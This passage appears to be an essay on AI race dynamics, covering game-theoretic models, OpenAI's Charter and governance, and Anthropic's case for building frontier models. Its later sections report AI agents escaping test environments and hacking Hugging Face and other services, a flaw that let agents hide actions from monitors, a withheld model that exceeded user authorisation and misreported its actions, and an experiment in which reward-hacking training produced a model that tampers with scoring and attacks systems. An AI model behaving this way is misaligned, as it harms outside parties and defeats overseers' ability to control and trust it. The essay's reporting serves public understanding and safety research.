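In the model, reducing enmity between teams never raises the risk of disaster, and the paper recommends building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Adding teams usually raises the risk, because it makes it more likely that some team is close behind the leader. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. At *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

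In the model, giving teams more information about each other makes the race more dangerous, a result the paper describes as surprising. A team that knows nothing about the field has to pick one safety level for every possible race, and cutting it slightly will change the result only if the race is very close. A leader that knows the runner-up is close has to cut its precautions sharply to stay ahead. A leader that knows the runner-up is far behind can take more precautions, but only up to the point of complete safety.

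Public knowledge isn't always the worst case. With two teams, *µ* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 67% if both teams know both capabilities and 78% if each knows only its own. It is still lowest, at 50%, if neither team knows either capability.

### Adding a careful company

The usual argument for founding a careful company, which Anthropic makes for itself, is that somebody will build the technology, so the builders had better be people who worry about it. In the model, that worry has to take the form of low enmity, because a team that mainly wants a safe outcome shouldn't mind much if another team achieves it.

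Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity. They mention unequal enmity as a possible refinement and leave it there, so the extension below is new here and isn't a result of theirs. If each rival *i* is Δ*ᵢ* behind the leader and has enmity *eᵢ*, the leader has to deter all of them at once, and can afford

*s* = the smallest value of Δ*ᵢ* ÷ *eᵢ* among its rivals, capped at 1.

In the earlier example, the leader and its rival are 0.2 apart, with enmity *e* = 0.5 and a 60% risk of disaster. Now a third company enters 0.1 behind the leader. If its enmity is also 0.5, the leader's safety level falls to 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2, and the risk rises to 80%. If the newcomer's enmity is 0.2, it would let the leader keep a safety level of 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5, but the old rival still holds the leader to 0.4, so the risk stays at 60%.

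As long as the entrant is behind, the best it can do is avoid causing harm. That requires an enmity of 0.25 or less if it is 0.1 behind, and 0.125 or less if it is 0.05 behind. The closer it gets to the leader, the weaker its desire to win must be. This is hard for a company that has raised money from investors and pays its staff in shares, since investors and staff both lose if a rival takes the market. The leader also has to believe that the entrant's enmity is this low, because a leader who mistakes it for an ordinary competitor will cut safety to 0.2 anyway.

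If the careful company takes the lead, its safety depends on how far ahead it is and how much its rivals want to win, and its own enmity no longer matters. If it finishes 0.1 ahead of the old leader, the risk is 80%, which is worse than if it had never entered. A lead of 0.2 brings the risk back to 60%, and 0.3 lowers it to 40%. Under this model, founding a careful company is therefore justified only if the founders expect to lead by more than the old leader would have. That looks difficult, since leads among language models averaged a couple of months in 2026.

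A leader could also refuse to race. Suppose there are only two teams, and the leader irreversibly commits to complete safety. The rival can now win with a safety level just under 0.8, so the risk falls from 60% to about 20%. The leader does no worse by its own standards, because 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) is 0.4, the same as it expected from racing. But if a third team is 0.1 behind the second, the same commitment makes things considerably worse. Those two teams compete with each other, the second has to cut its safety level to 0.2 to stay ahead, and the risk rises to 80%.

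These numbers come from a simplified model, and nobody knows how to measure a real company's enmity. They do show that "we are more careful than the others" isn't a sufficient argument, because it also matters how close the others are and how they will react.

### Making caution pay

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, accept in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that a race to the bottom is possible, and ask why other industries mostly avoid one. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, yet they don't usually compete by skipping safety tests. Askell and her coauthors think the most likely explanation is that regulators, courts and customers have made unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them.

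They treat responsible development as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful but each expects to gain by being careless. Suppose a company thinks there is a probability *p* that its competitor will be careful. Let *a* be its payoff if both are careful, *b* if it is careful alone, *c* if it is careless while the competitor is careful, and *d* if both are careless. (This *c* has nothing to do with capability.) Being careful is rational when

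*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

Each of the five factors that make cooperation likelier changes one of these letters.

| Factor | Change | What could bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises | Companies let others see what they are doing |
| Shared upside | *a* rises | Customers pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | *b* rises | Joint research makes precautions cheaper |
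| Low advantage | *c* falls | Courts and regulators make carelessness costly |
| Shared downside | *d* falls | Customers avoid unsafe products, whoever makes them |

Suppose that *a* = 10, *b* = 0, *c* = 12 and *d* = 4. A company then does better by being careless, whatever its competitor does. Now suppose that lawsuits and fines reduce *c* to 8 and *d* to 2. Even a selfish company should then be careful if it thinks its competitor is more than 50% likely to be careful. If customers also reward a company that is careful alone, raising *b* to 1, that likelihood only needs to be above one third.

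Trust can also build on itself because the game is repeated. A company that cheats this year can expect its competitors to retaliate next year, and a company that demonstrably trusts another gives it a reason to reciprocate. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams play only once, and then the world changes permanently. Askell and colleagues consider such a finishing line speculative. A race might go on indefinitely as companies try to stay ahead. They also point out that coming first isn't always an advantage, because a later company can copy the first one's research and learn from its mistakes. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model how first-mover advantages can make firms deploy AI too early, and how firms may also delay to learn from their rivals' experiments.

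Askell and colleagues are fairly pessimistic about how well courts, regulators and customers can restrain AI companies. Customers can't judge whether a complex model is safe, and the developer may not be able to either. Many of the harms fall on people who never bought the product. A large enough disaster would cost more than a company or its insurer could pay, so the company has little reason to care about damage beyond that amount. Regulators may not understand the technology, and companies can move abroad. If AI advances in sudden jumps, a developer could gain a decisive advantage before any court or customer reacted.

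Extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit. Liability can still discourage the smaller failures that come first, and a company that learns to prevent those may be better prepared for a large one. Rules that apply before release seem more promising for the worst risks, as the paper acknowledges.

They also compare two industries' attempts to police themselves. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, possibly because the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real penalties.

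### What the two accounts leave out

Askell and colleagues admit that their game is simplified. Its companies are either careful or careless, choose deliberately, and can all see what the others have done. Real companies can be somewhat careful, become careless without noticing, and disagree about whether somebody has broken an agreement. Askell and colleagues also take the competitors as given and don't ask whether a careful person should start another company.

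The larger omission in Armstrong and colleagues' model is time. Slowing every team down doesn't reduce the risk, because each team simply chooses its level of safety and doesn't need years of research to reach it. The model therefore has the odd implication that a researcher can make the race safer by doing capabilities work, provided she does it for the leader. With the leader 0.2 ahead and *e* = 0.5, adding 0.02 to the leader's capability lowers the risk from 60% to 56%, while adding the same amount to the runner-up's raises it to 64%. The model can't represent the objection that such work brings dangerous systems sooner.

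Safety research fits the model more naturally, though this again requires extending it. Suppose a researcher finds a technique that halves the speed a team must give up for each unit of safety, and every team can use it. The leader in the example can then reach a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4, and the risk falls from 60% to 20%. This is probably the model's best argument for a safety researcher to join a developer, but it depends on her employer sharing the technique with the other teams.

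Both accounts also treat a company as a single decision-maker. People at a real developer disagree about the danger and some can leave, so the company's enmity presumably depends on who stays.

### Whether more competitors make it worse

Economists have since built models without some of these simplifications, and they disagree about the effect of the number of competitors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes that every developer ends up with a product and that any one of them can cause the catastrophe. The risk then depends only on the least careful developer. Any developer more careful than that gives up some chance of winning without reducing the risk, so in equilibrium they all choose the same level of caution, which the most reckless of them determines.

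In Polborn's formula, two is the worst number of competitors if the most reckless developer would gain less from winning than it would lose in a catastrophe. With more competitors, a small increase in recklessness is less likely to decide who wins. If the most reckless developer would gain more from winning than it would lose in a catastrophe, going from two competitors to three makes matters worse. A careful newcomer can therefore help a little in this model, but only by adding to the number of competitors. Its carefulness makes no difference, because it will end up as reckless as everyone else.

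Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach the opposite conclusion about the number of firms. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed. The two models share an author but give different results because their assumptions differ, and it isn't obvious which assumptions describe AI better. A newcomer with new investment also complicates the comparison, because it adds to the industry's total resources as well as dividing them among more firms.

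In the 2026 model, when there are more than a certain number of firms, they race even though each expects achieving AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains why in a summary from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This reasoning is close to the only justification for building superintelligence that Carlsmith considers viable. But every firm can reason this way, and together they create the race they use to justify taking part.

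According to the paper, a careful entrant can still help if it is a government-sponsored project that puts safety before speed, because such a project can make private competitors more cautious. A public project doesn't have to repay investors, so it could plausibly have the low enmity that a private company would find hard to keep.

### Speed, secrecy and retaliation

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race that unfolds over time. Two firms choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what is safe, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and purely selfish firms can hold each other to a safe pace. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what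 each firm expects the other to do.

This model gives more reason for hope than Armstrong and colleagues' because a firm that slows down can speed up again if its rival cheats. But it requires the firms to believe in the danger and to count it as a harm to themselves. In the safe-pace equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader waits if it has gone too far past the safe level. A careful company that hurries to the frontier so it can then slow down may therefore be behaving consistently.

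Knowing more about a rival also helps here. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, had already found that competitors may relax if they learn they are far apart, or race harder if they learn they are close. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage greatly improves the chance of winning. In Armstrong and colleagues' model the slightest advantage always wins, so information is at its most harmful there. Where competitors can respond to what they see, there is a good case for companies being open about how capable their private systems are.

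*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence on whether people behave like this. Participants played in pairs for at least five rounds. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which paid more immediately and moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe choices raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

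The experiment didn't support the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and tests of their general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the decisions of 338 participants. An opponent's unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafe development in the next round. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was weaker and depended on what else the analysis included.

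This result fits what Askell and colleagues say about trust, but it is exploratory. The experiment also leaves out the central feature of an AI race, that one competitor's risks can endanger everyone, because setbacks hit only the player who had taken the risks. It is better evidence of how people respond to a careless competitor than of how they weigh a danger to everybody.

### One company's restraint

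Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a model to estimate how much one careful developer could achieve. Three companies each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making their AI more capable. Safety knowledge accumulates over time, so in this model slower development usually makes the result safer. When the companies race, they take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed the research rule that best served their joint interests, the same progress would take 69 months, with about a 4% chance of catastrophe.

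Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls them illustrative. He also sets the strength of the competition so that the companies choose the speed he assumed. The model therefore can't test whether competition is why real companies hurry. If it is, the model indicates what might slow them down.

If one company alone adopts the joint rule, it achieves much less than if all three do, because the other two slow down only partly. Doing more safety research without slowing down also achieves much less. Even if every company had to put 25% of its computing power into safety research, instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would be 53.6%. On these figures, a careful company that keeps pace with the others is still taking part in something very dangerous, even if it does a lot of excellent safety research.

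The companies would also slow to the joint pace if each published all its capability findings immediately. No company could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying, and each company's research would increase its own danger as much as everyone else's. Publishing everything is the opposite of Yudkowsky's research closure. Gan concedes that real releases come late, leave things out and reach foreign competitors. His model also doesn't include the kind of reckless developer Yudkowsky wanted to keep the ideas from.

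Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about restraint by a single firm. If it can credibly commit to going more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. In Gan's model, competitors also respond, but only partly, and he warns that they might not slow down at all under a different prize structure. In both models, the firm has to keep its commitment even when breaking it would be profitable. Askell and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2018 promise as an example of a commitment to avoid a race. OpenAI said that if a careful project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

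## OpenAI's charter under commercial pressure

OpenAI made that promise in its Charter, a short statement of principles it published in April 2018, when it was still a nonprofit. Much of the Charter could appeal to a researcher who feared a race. OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It committed to using any influence it gained over AGI for everyone's benefit, and to avoiding uses that harmed humanity or unduly concentrated power. It expected to need a lot of money, so it promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and backers. It also expected to publish less of its research as safety concerns grew, which was a step towards the closure Yudkowsky wanted.

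The most unusual part of the Charter was the promise to stop competing with another project. It covered only a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project", so OpenAI could keep competing with a reckless one.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, OpenAI could greatly reduce the risk of disaster by stepping aside. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead of OpenAI and 0.3 ahead of a third company, and every company has an enmity of 0.5. Competition from OpenAI limits the leader to a safety level of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, so the risk is 60%. If OpenAI withdraws, the leader only has to deter the third company, so it can raise its safety level to 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, and the risk falls to 40%. If OpenAI's help then adds 0.1 to the lead, the risk falls to 20%.

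### When OpenAI would have to stop

OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but it gave an example of a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but didn't define success. If success means building AGI, a rival with a 70% chance of doing so within two years meets the condition. If it means building AGI safely, and the rival's system has a 60% chance of being safe, the chance of success is only 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, so OpenAI can keep competing.

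The promise also applies only if the rival is ahead. When the lead among language models changes hands every seven weeks or so, OpenAI can nearly always say that it may reach AGI first. Two companies could even make the same promise and both keep racing, because each was sure that it was ahead and that it was the careful one.

OpenAI never said who would decide whether a rival was careful enough, and close enough to AGI, that OpenAI should stop competing and help it. By default, OpenAI's own directors and executives would have to certify that a competitor was careful and then give up the market to it. The obvious candidate is Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded. No rival has a contract entitling it to OpenAI's help, and no employee can demand that OpenAI provide that help. OpenAI accepted outside judgement on a related question in its October 2025 agreement with Microsoft, which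 provided for an independent panel to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. A similar panel could have assessed rivals.

OpenAI also said in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. An employee would therefore spend her time helping OpenAI stay in front, and the promise to stop competing would matter only if she and her colleagues failed.

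### Whether the promise still stands

In April, Altman (2026) set out five new principles in *Our principles*: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They don't include the Charter's promise to step aside. Euronews (2026) compared the two documents and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. In June, OpenAI (2026) said the five principles guide its work, though the Charter was still on its website that month. OpenAI doesn't seem to have formally withdrawn the promise, but a job applicant would be unwise to count on it. In *Our principles*, Altman promised to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he didn't mention the old promise.

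Altman comes closest to replacing the old promise when he says he expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is broader than the old promise, since it could apply even when OpenAI is ahead. But it is much weaker, because Altman doesn't say what would trigger this cooperation or that OpenAI would stop competing.

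A respectable argument for dropping the promise is that a leader that absorbed its nearest rival would hold more power, even though it would also have more time to be careful. Euronews quotes Altman comparing AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and he thinks the only remedy is to share the technology so widely that nobody holds the ring. Someone who judges a developer mainly by how it distributes power could therefore prefer the 2026 principles, but they leave out the part of the Charter that addressed a race, which is a loss for anyone who mainly fears one.

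OpenAI also shortened the mission statement in its tax filings. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that the 2024 version is a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, with no mention of safety. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) connects the loss of the word "safely" with OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. The change is weaker evidence of commercial pressure than it looks, because the new sentence nearly matches the mission sentence in the 2018 Charter, which didn't contain "safely" either.

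### Capped profits and the board's dismissal of Altman

OpenAI needed more computing power than donors would pay for, so in 2019 it created a company that could take investment, under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says the cap was there to remove any incentive to chase unlimited profit and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous.

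The cap on returns could discourage investors from backing a risky launch. Suppose a launch has a 90% chance of tripling the company's value and a 10% chance of destroying it. An investor with no cap expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 times her current stake, so she favours the launch. An investor who has already reached the cap can't gain from it and expects 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 times her stake, so she should oppose it. But an investor who has made ten times her money is still far below the cap and favours the launch as much as an investor with no cap, so the cap restrained nobody for most of the company's growth.

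In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to make another large investment in OpenAI. Fortune (2023), which had seen the terms, wrote that OpenAI was in effect lending itself to Microsoft until Microsoft had recovered its money and made a profit.

The nonprofit's board still had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, and on 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman. The directors said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within a week, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

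The employees had several reasons to sign. Many of them trusted Altman, and the directors hadn't explained themselves. A planned sale of staff shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, would probably have collapsed without him.

OpenAI commissioned a law firm to review the affair and published a summary in March 2024. The firm found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI said the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. In May 2024, Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said Altman had withheld information from the board and given it inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. OpenAI never published the full review, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, the board's legal authority was of little use once the staff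 and the main investor were prepared to rebuild the company elsewhere.

### Computing power for safety

Four months before the dismissal, OpenAI had set up a "superalignment" team to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far.

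The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, a fifth of that stock would be less than 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two. Even so, Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never got close to its share and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

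Sutskever and Leike resigned that month. Leike, who had run the team, wrote publicly that it had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint fits those of Fortune's anonymous sources. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups.

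Altman then led a new safety committee but had left it by September 2024. Fortune (2024) interpreted his departure as a response to concerns about conflicts of interest. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became the committee's chair.

In May 2024, Vox also published details of the agreements that barred departing staff from criticising OpenAI. Altman said he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to people's vested equity, and that OpenAI had never taken any back. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to do so, though he may have signed them without reading closely. Within a week or so of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements.

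For six years, people deciding whether to join OpenAI could read its Charter, but some former staff who knew how well the company was following it risked losing their shares if they talked about it. Applicants therefore could not assume that former staff had no complaints just because they heard none.

### The restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the company. Former employees were among those who objected, and in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI agreed to keep that control. The restructuring, completed in October 2025, turned the company into a public benefit corporation, which may weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' profits. It also removed the cap on investors' returns and left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26% of the shares. Altman said the cap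 made sense when one project seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors.

OpenAI made formal commitments to the two attorneys general. Fortune (2025) singles out the promise that safety and security decisions will come before financial considerations. Kolter's committee can stop a release. He sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He may still attend all the company's board meetings and see the information that board receives about safety decisions.

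Investors gained from the end of the profit cap, but the safety rules are probably stronger in one respect, because state officials can now object if OpenAI breaks them. Nobody outside the company had that role under the Charter. The main weakness is that when the restructuring took effect, every member of the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the board of the company the Foundation was supposed to control.

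In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to Kolter's committee. Christiano is the alignment researcher whom Yudkowsky rated highly in 2017, so the committee has gained someone who can judge a technical safety plan himself. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

### The attack on Hugging Face and the pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), some of them broke out of the test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and four other services. Hundreds of agents, model copies that can run code and act on their own, worked together on the attack. OpenAI says they were trying to complete the test. An unreleased research model did most of the attack, with some help from GPT-5.6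 Sol.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company's own investigation found evidence that its training may have inadvertently encouraged this behaviour. In one training run, agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their surroundings.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves by trial and error, stayed on hold, while smaller ones continued. OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its responsible scaling policy, the Preparedness Framework.

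In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained it and stopped training its most capable models. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its own systems. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it found no easy route to the internet that agents could have used without its monitors detecting them.

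On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model hadn't quite met the bar for staying within what users had authorised and for reporting what it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also quotes Jain on a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up on difficult tasks.

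OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning on its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced the restart on 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that evaluate AI systems, had described several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

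### Whether caution survived

OpenAI can reasonably say that its caution put it at a disadvantage. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, about half the time a model typically spends at the top of Epoch AI's index. They covered different parts of the work, so the true delay could be shorter or longer. Still, a company that cared only about winning would presumably have kept training while it repaired the fault.

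But both pauses followed incidents, and OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the worst one. Anthropic says its decision to delay pretraining new models by six weeks was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. This is Anthropic's own account, but it is at least an example of a pause that wasn't prompted by an accident.

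OpenAI's threshold for stopping seems to have fallen. In July it stopped only after an attack on other companies, and in September limited internet access was enough. GPT-6.1 Astra is even better evidence, because OpenAI held it back before any customer had used it. But OpenAI may not have sacrificed much, since businesses don't want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did.

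So caution survived at OpenAI, mostly as a willingness to stop and repair faults that had already appeared. An engineer who joined to do the repairs could do a lot of good. But this kind of caution would be far less useful against the catastrophe that worries people like Carlsmith and Coxon, because nobody could pause afterwards and fix the cause. The pauses were also short by the standards of anyone who expects alignment to be hard. Yudkowsky wanted a careful project to be able to spend a year, and in Gan's model, companies acting in their joint interest would take 51 months longer than when they race.

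OpenAI says it can't do much more alone. Its November statement proposes that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people, and that each show it has adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. Otherwise, careful developers would fall behind. This is the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues described, and OpenAI is probably right about it. But OpenAI could have kept a promise in its Charter by itself, while the new proposal depends on every other developer. InfoCom points out that OpenAI doesn't say who would enforce the limits. OpenAI wants to base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but outsiders can't verify the perplexity figures it has published.

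### What an employee can rely on

The Charter did little to bind OpenAI. The company wrote the promise to step aside, would have judged for itself when it applied, and could leave it out of the next set of principles without penalty. A mission statement can still help an employee in an argument with her manager and give journalists a standard to hold the company to. But accepting a job because of one would be a mistake unless somebody outside the company can enforce it.

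A nonprofit board is a stronger safeguard than a statement because it has legal powers, but in 2023 OpenAI's board could not use them against people who were free to leave and take the company's value with them. The commitments to the attorneys general don't remove that problem, though they may make it easier for directors to stop a particular model. Stopping a model is a much smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive and wouldn't give the whole staff a reason to leave.

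Staff pressure is the strongest force in this history, and its greatest success was restoring the chief executive whom safety-minded board members had tried to remove. Employees who want more caution are usually a minority, and OpenAI can fire them, as it did in the autumn of 2026 with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

Current AI models reason by writing out intermediate steps, which people can read to monitor what a model is doing. Balesni and others at OpenAI had been trying to preserve this useful accident. A model that reasoned more internally might be more capable but would be harder to monitor. By August the group had drafted a proposal that companies agree not to build such models. Balesni said he had permission to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. After a news site published details of a model's design,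 OpenAI investigated the leak, examined the researchers' phones and found disappearing messages in chats with Greenblatt, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times.

OpenAI says it fired the three for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out". The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* notes that the company has also alleged a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details. All three deny leaking anything and say they never received a written explanation. Greenblatt denies being the source. A company has to protect its designs, and Yudkowsky would want it to be stricter than OpenAI is. Without the evidence, outsiders can't tell whether these dismissals were fair.

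They may still have discouraged other employees. Korbak says colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. Yet at the end of November OpenAI moved toward the researchers' idea, proposing that the test for passing the first capability threshold should be whether people can still monitor the model. It may have reached that view without the researchers, since its research leaders had said they agreed about monitoring.

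Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may talk to auditors. An applicant can ask to see those rules before she signs, and she can ask whether she would be free to criticise the company after leaving.

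## Anthropic's case for competing at the frontier

A researcher who doubts OpenAI's promises can apply to Anthropic, another company building advanced AI. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 because they were afraid of what the technology might do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was one of them and had written most of OpenAI's Charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

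Their fullest explanation is still Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Combined with later statements, it gives an argument in four steps:

1. Very powerful AI will probably arrive soon, whether or not Anthropic builds it.
2. Researchers need frontier models to learn how to make such AI safe.
3. A careful company at the frontier can set standards that its rivals copy, and can give governments evidence of the danger.
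4. Selling the models pays for all this without making the company careless.

The essay barely covers the fourth step, which Amodei argued for later. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that he told Fortune businesses want models they can easily control and understand, which would mean that safety helps sales.

All four steps are empirical, so evidence could refute any of them. Even if all four are true, Anthropic should compete only if the good it does at the frontier outweighs the harm of speeding up the race. Anthropic recognised this trade-off in a 2023 essay and called it a balancing act, but didn't explain how anyone could tell if it was getting the balance wrong. Andy Matuschak objected in his notes *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety* that the essay never discusses incentives. Founders, investors and employees would all gain from going faster, and he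 wanted a reason to believe that they wouldn't do so.

### Whether others will build it anyway

Anthropic's evidence for the first step was that the computing power used for the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and that models improve predictably with more of it. In 2019 it had seemed that progress might stall on some abilities, such as logical reasoning, but these had since improved. Anthropic thought rapid progress was more likely than not to continue, and acknowledged that building AI for a living might have biased its judgment.

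This is good evidence that AI will improve while companies keep spending on it, but much weaker evidence about what happens if one of them stops. The forecasters also helped make their forecast come true, since members of Anthropic's founding team had led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI.

The first step would be wrong if the frontier would be much less advanced without Anthropic, or if governments were ready to stop all developers. Anthropic's decision in 2022 to train the first version of Claude and keep it for safety research was a small test of this step. About three months after Amodei decided against a release, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the rush he had wanted to avoid began anyway. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that waiting cost the company billions of dollars. So one company's restraint delayed the rush by a few months at most. By 2026, leads had become so short that rivals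 would soon have replaced any single Anthropic model.

Other developers might have moved more slowly without Anthropic to chase, though. In 2022 it had about 50 employees, and its absence would hardly have affected anyone's plans. In the first nine months of 2026 its revenue was $33.24 billion, up about 1,200% in a year, according to CNBC's *Anthropic IPO live updates* (2026). Rivals have to respond to a competitor of that size, and its success encourages investors to fund the whole industry. As Anthropic grows more successful, it has less reason to treat the pace of AI as something other people decide.

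Every developer, including those Anthropic considers reckless, can argue that the technology is coming regardless, so the argument gives a researcher no reason to choose one over another. If the technology is coming regardless, Anthropic only has to make its arrival somewhat safer than it would otherwise have been. The other steps in Anthropic's case have to establish that it does.

### Whether safety research needs frontier models

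Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking so. The most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety techniques work only on large models. Researchers need to see how well their techniques work as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will probably require large models.

An experiment by Anthropic supports this. The environments in which a model practises tasks during reinforcement learning can accidentally reward cheating. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes deliberately training a large model on 80 of Anthropic's own environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the resulting model was willing to break out of its test environment and attack other organisations' systems, tamper with its own scoring, and, to satisfy a grader, give advice on making biological weapons.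 The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's released models, behaved much better in the cybersecurity simulations. Outsiders would have struggled to run this experiment because they have neither the model nor the environments.

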